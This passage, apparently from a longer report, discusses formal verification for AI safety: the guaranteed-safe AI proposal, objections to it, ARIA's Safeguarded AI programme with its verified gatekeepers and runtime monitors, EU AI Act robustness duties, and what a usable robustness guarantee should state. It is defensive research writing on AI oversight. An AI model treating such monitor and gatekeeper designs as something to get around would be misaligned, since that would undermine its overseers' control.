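Dalrymple and colleagues want to make such arguments mathematical for AI systems in general. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model or bounds the probability that it doesn't. In Bak and Tran's work, the three parts are the equations of flight, the 500-foot limit and the backward search.

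The first two parts are much harder to supply for a general assistant. Engineers can write equations for an aircraft, but a model of an economy would probably have to be learned from data. Unlike the routine rules for avoiding collisions, a rule against "harmful" advice needs a definition of harm and a way to predict what people will do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them.

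Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain programming errors, but not a defective transistor or a failed landing. By one estimate that Dickson cites, even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson also doubts that anyone will soon be able to model the most serious threats. In 2022, simulating a single minimal cell for 20 minutes was close to the limit of what researchers could do, and predicting the effects of a new virus might require simulating a human body for years.

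Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. Every safety argument depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. A guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 10,000 steps still gives 99% confidence. If the chance is one in 10,000, confidence falls to 37%.

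Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, an argument Melo and colleagues also make. Another commenter noted that some proposals address much narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can be made unable to produce certain known pathogens. That avoids simulating a human body, but it gives no protection against pathogens that aren't on the list. A third commenter argued that proving a program behaves as intended is much easier than proving that it can't harm anything else, since the second proof needs a description of every weakness in the rest of the world.

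The collision-avoidance networks show that even a crude world model can be useful. Proving a design safe in an idealised model doesn't establish that it is safe in the air, but a failure in that model is strong evidence against the design, since real conditions are mostly harder.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024. Its programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme now develops general tools for AI-assisted proof and applies them first to cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall for power grids and air traffic control as a test case.

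AI systems can increasingly write the proofs, and they helped write those for the 2026 results on robust learning. Ammann expects people's main task to shift to checking the specifications and assumptions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that AI tools that produce verified software are welcome but can't replace other work on AI safety.

### What current rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup plans and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure now have until 2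 December 2027. Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into products.

Other laws may partly replace these duties in some industries. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the European Commission can limit the Act's application where an industry's own rules contain similar requirements, and that machinery will get separate requirements. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published guidance on machine learning in 2024. It asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, test the system's stability and robustness under those conditions, and give numerical bounds on how well the model generalises.

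The theory can supply some of this evidence. If a system takes only a few numerical inputs, engineers can round them and check every case. For small changes to pixels, they can report certified accuracy. But the general bounds from learning theory aren't useful for large networks with realistic amounts of data. For a system that reads job applications, there is no agreed perturbation set to certify, so its developer would have to rely on attack tests and on limiting what the system can do.

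Extreme reliability is a problem for technical standards too. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes a much stricter rule, which would outlaw artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as drugs without such bounds are already illegal.

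### What a usable guarantee would state

A guarantee is useful to an engineer only if it specifies the property it covers, the threat model, its assumptions about the data, and what must be given up to obtain it.

Whether a system passes can depend on which property is chosen. Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by whether they reduce the total number of near-collisions in simulations. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some near-collisions that would not have happened without it, as when ACAS Xu turned an aircraft back into another's path. Proving that a system never causes a near-collision is much harder than proving that it reduces the total number.

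The threat model has to limit the attacker enough that a defense is possible. Bak and Tran note that no collision-avoidance system can protect an aircraft from a faster one that is trying to hit it, so a guarantee has to assume limits on how the other aircraft moves. For a software assistant, the threat model has to list which sources an attacker can write to, because the labels depend on that list.

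Engineers also need to be able to check the assumptions about the data while the system runs. Instruments can measure an aircraft's speed, but none can show that photographs follow a strongly log-concave distribution. Ammann's programme includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model and report any that don't fit.

The drawbacks of making a system robust include lost accuracy, refused tasks, added computing time and the work of reviewing the argument that it is robust. The National Research Council suggests, as a rule of thumb, that reviewing a dependability case should cost at most a tenth as much as constructing it. Many theorems about robustness give the resources required only up to an unknown constant, which may determine whether a system needs thousands or millions of examples.
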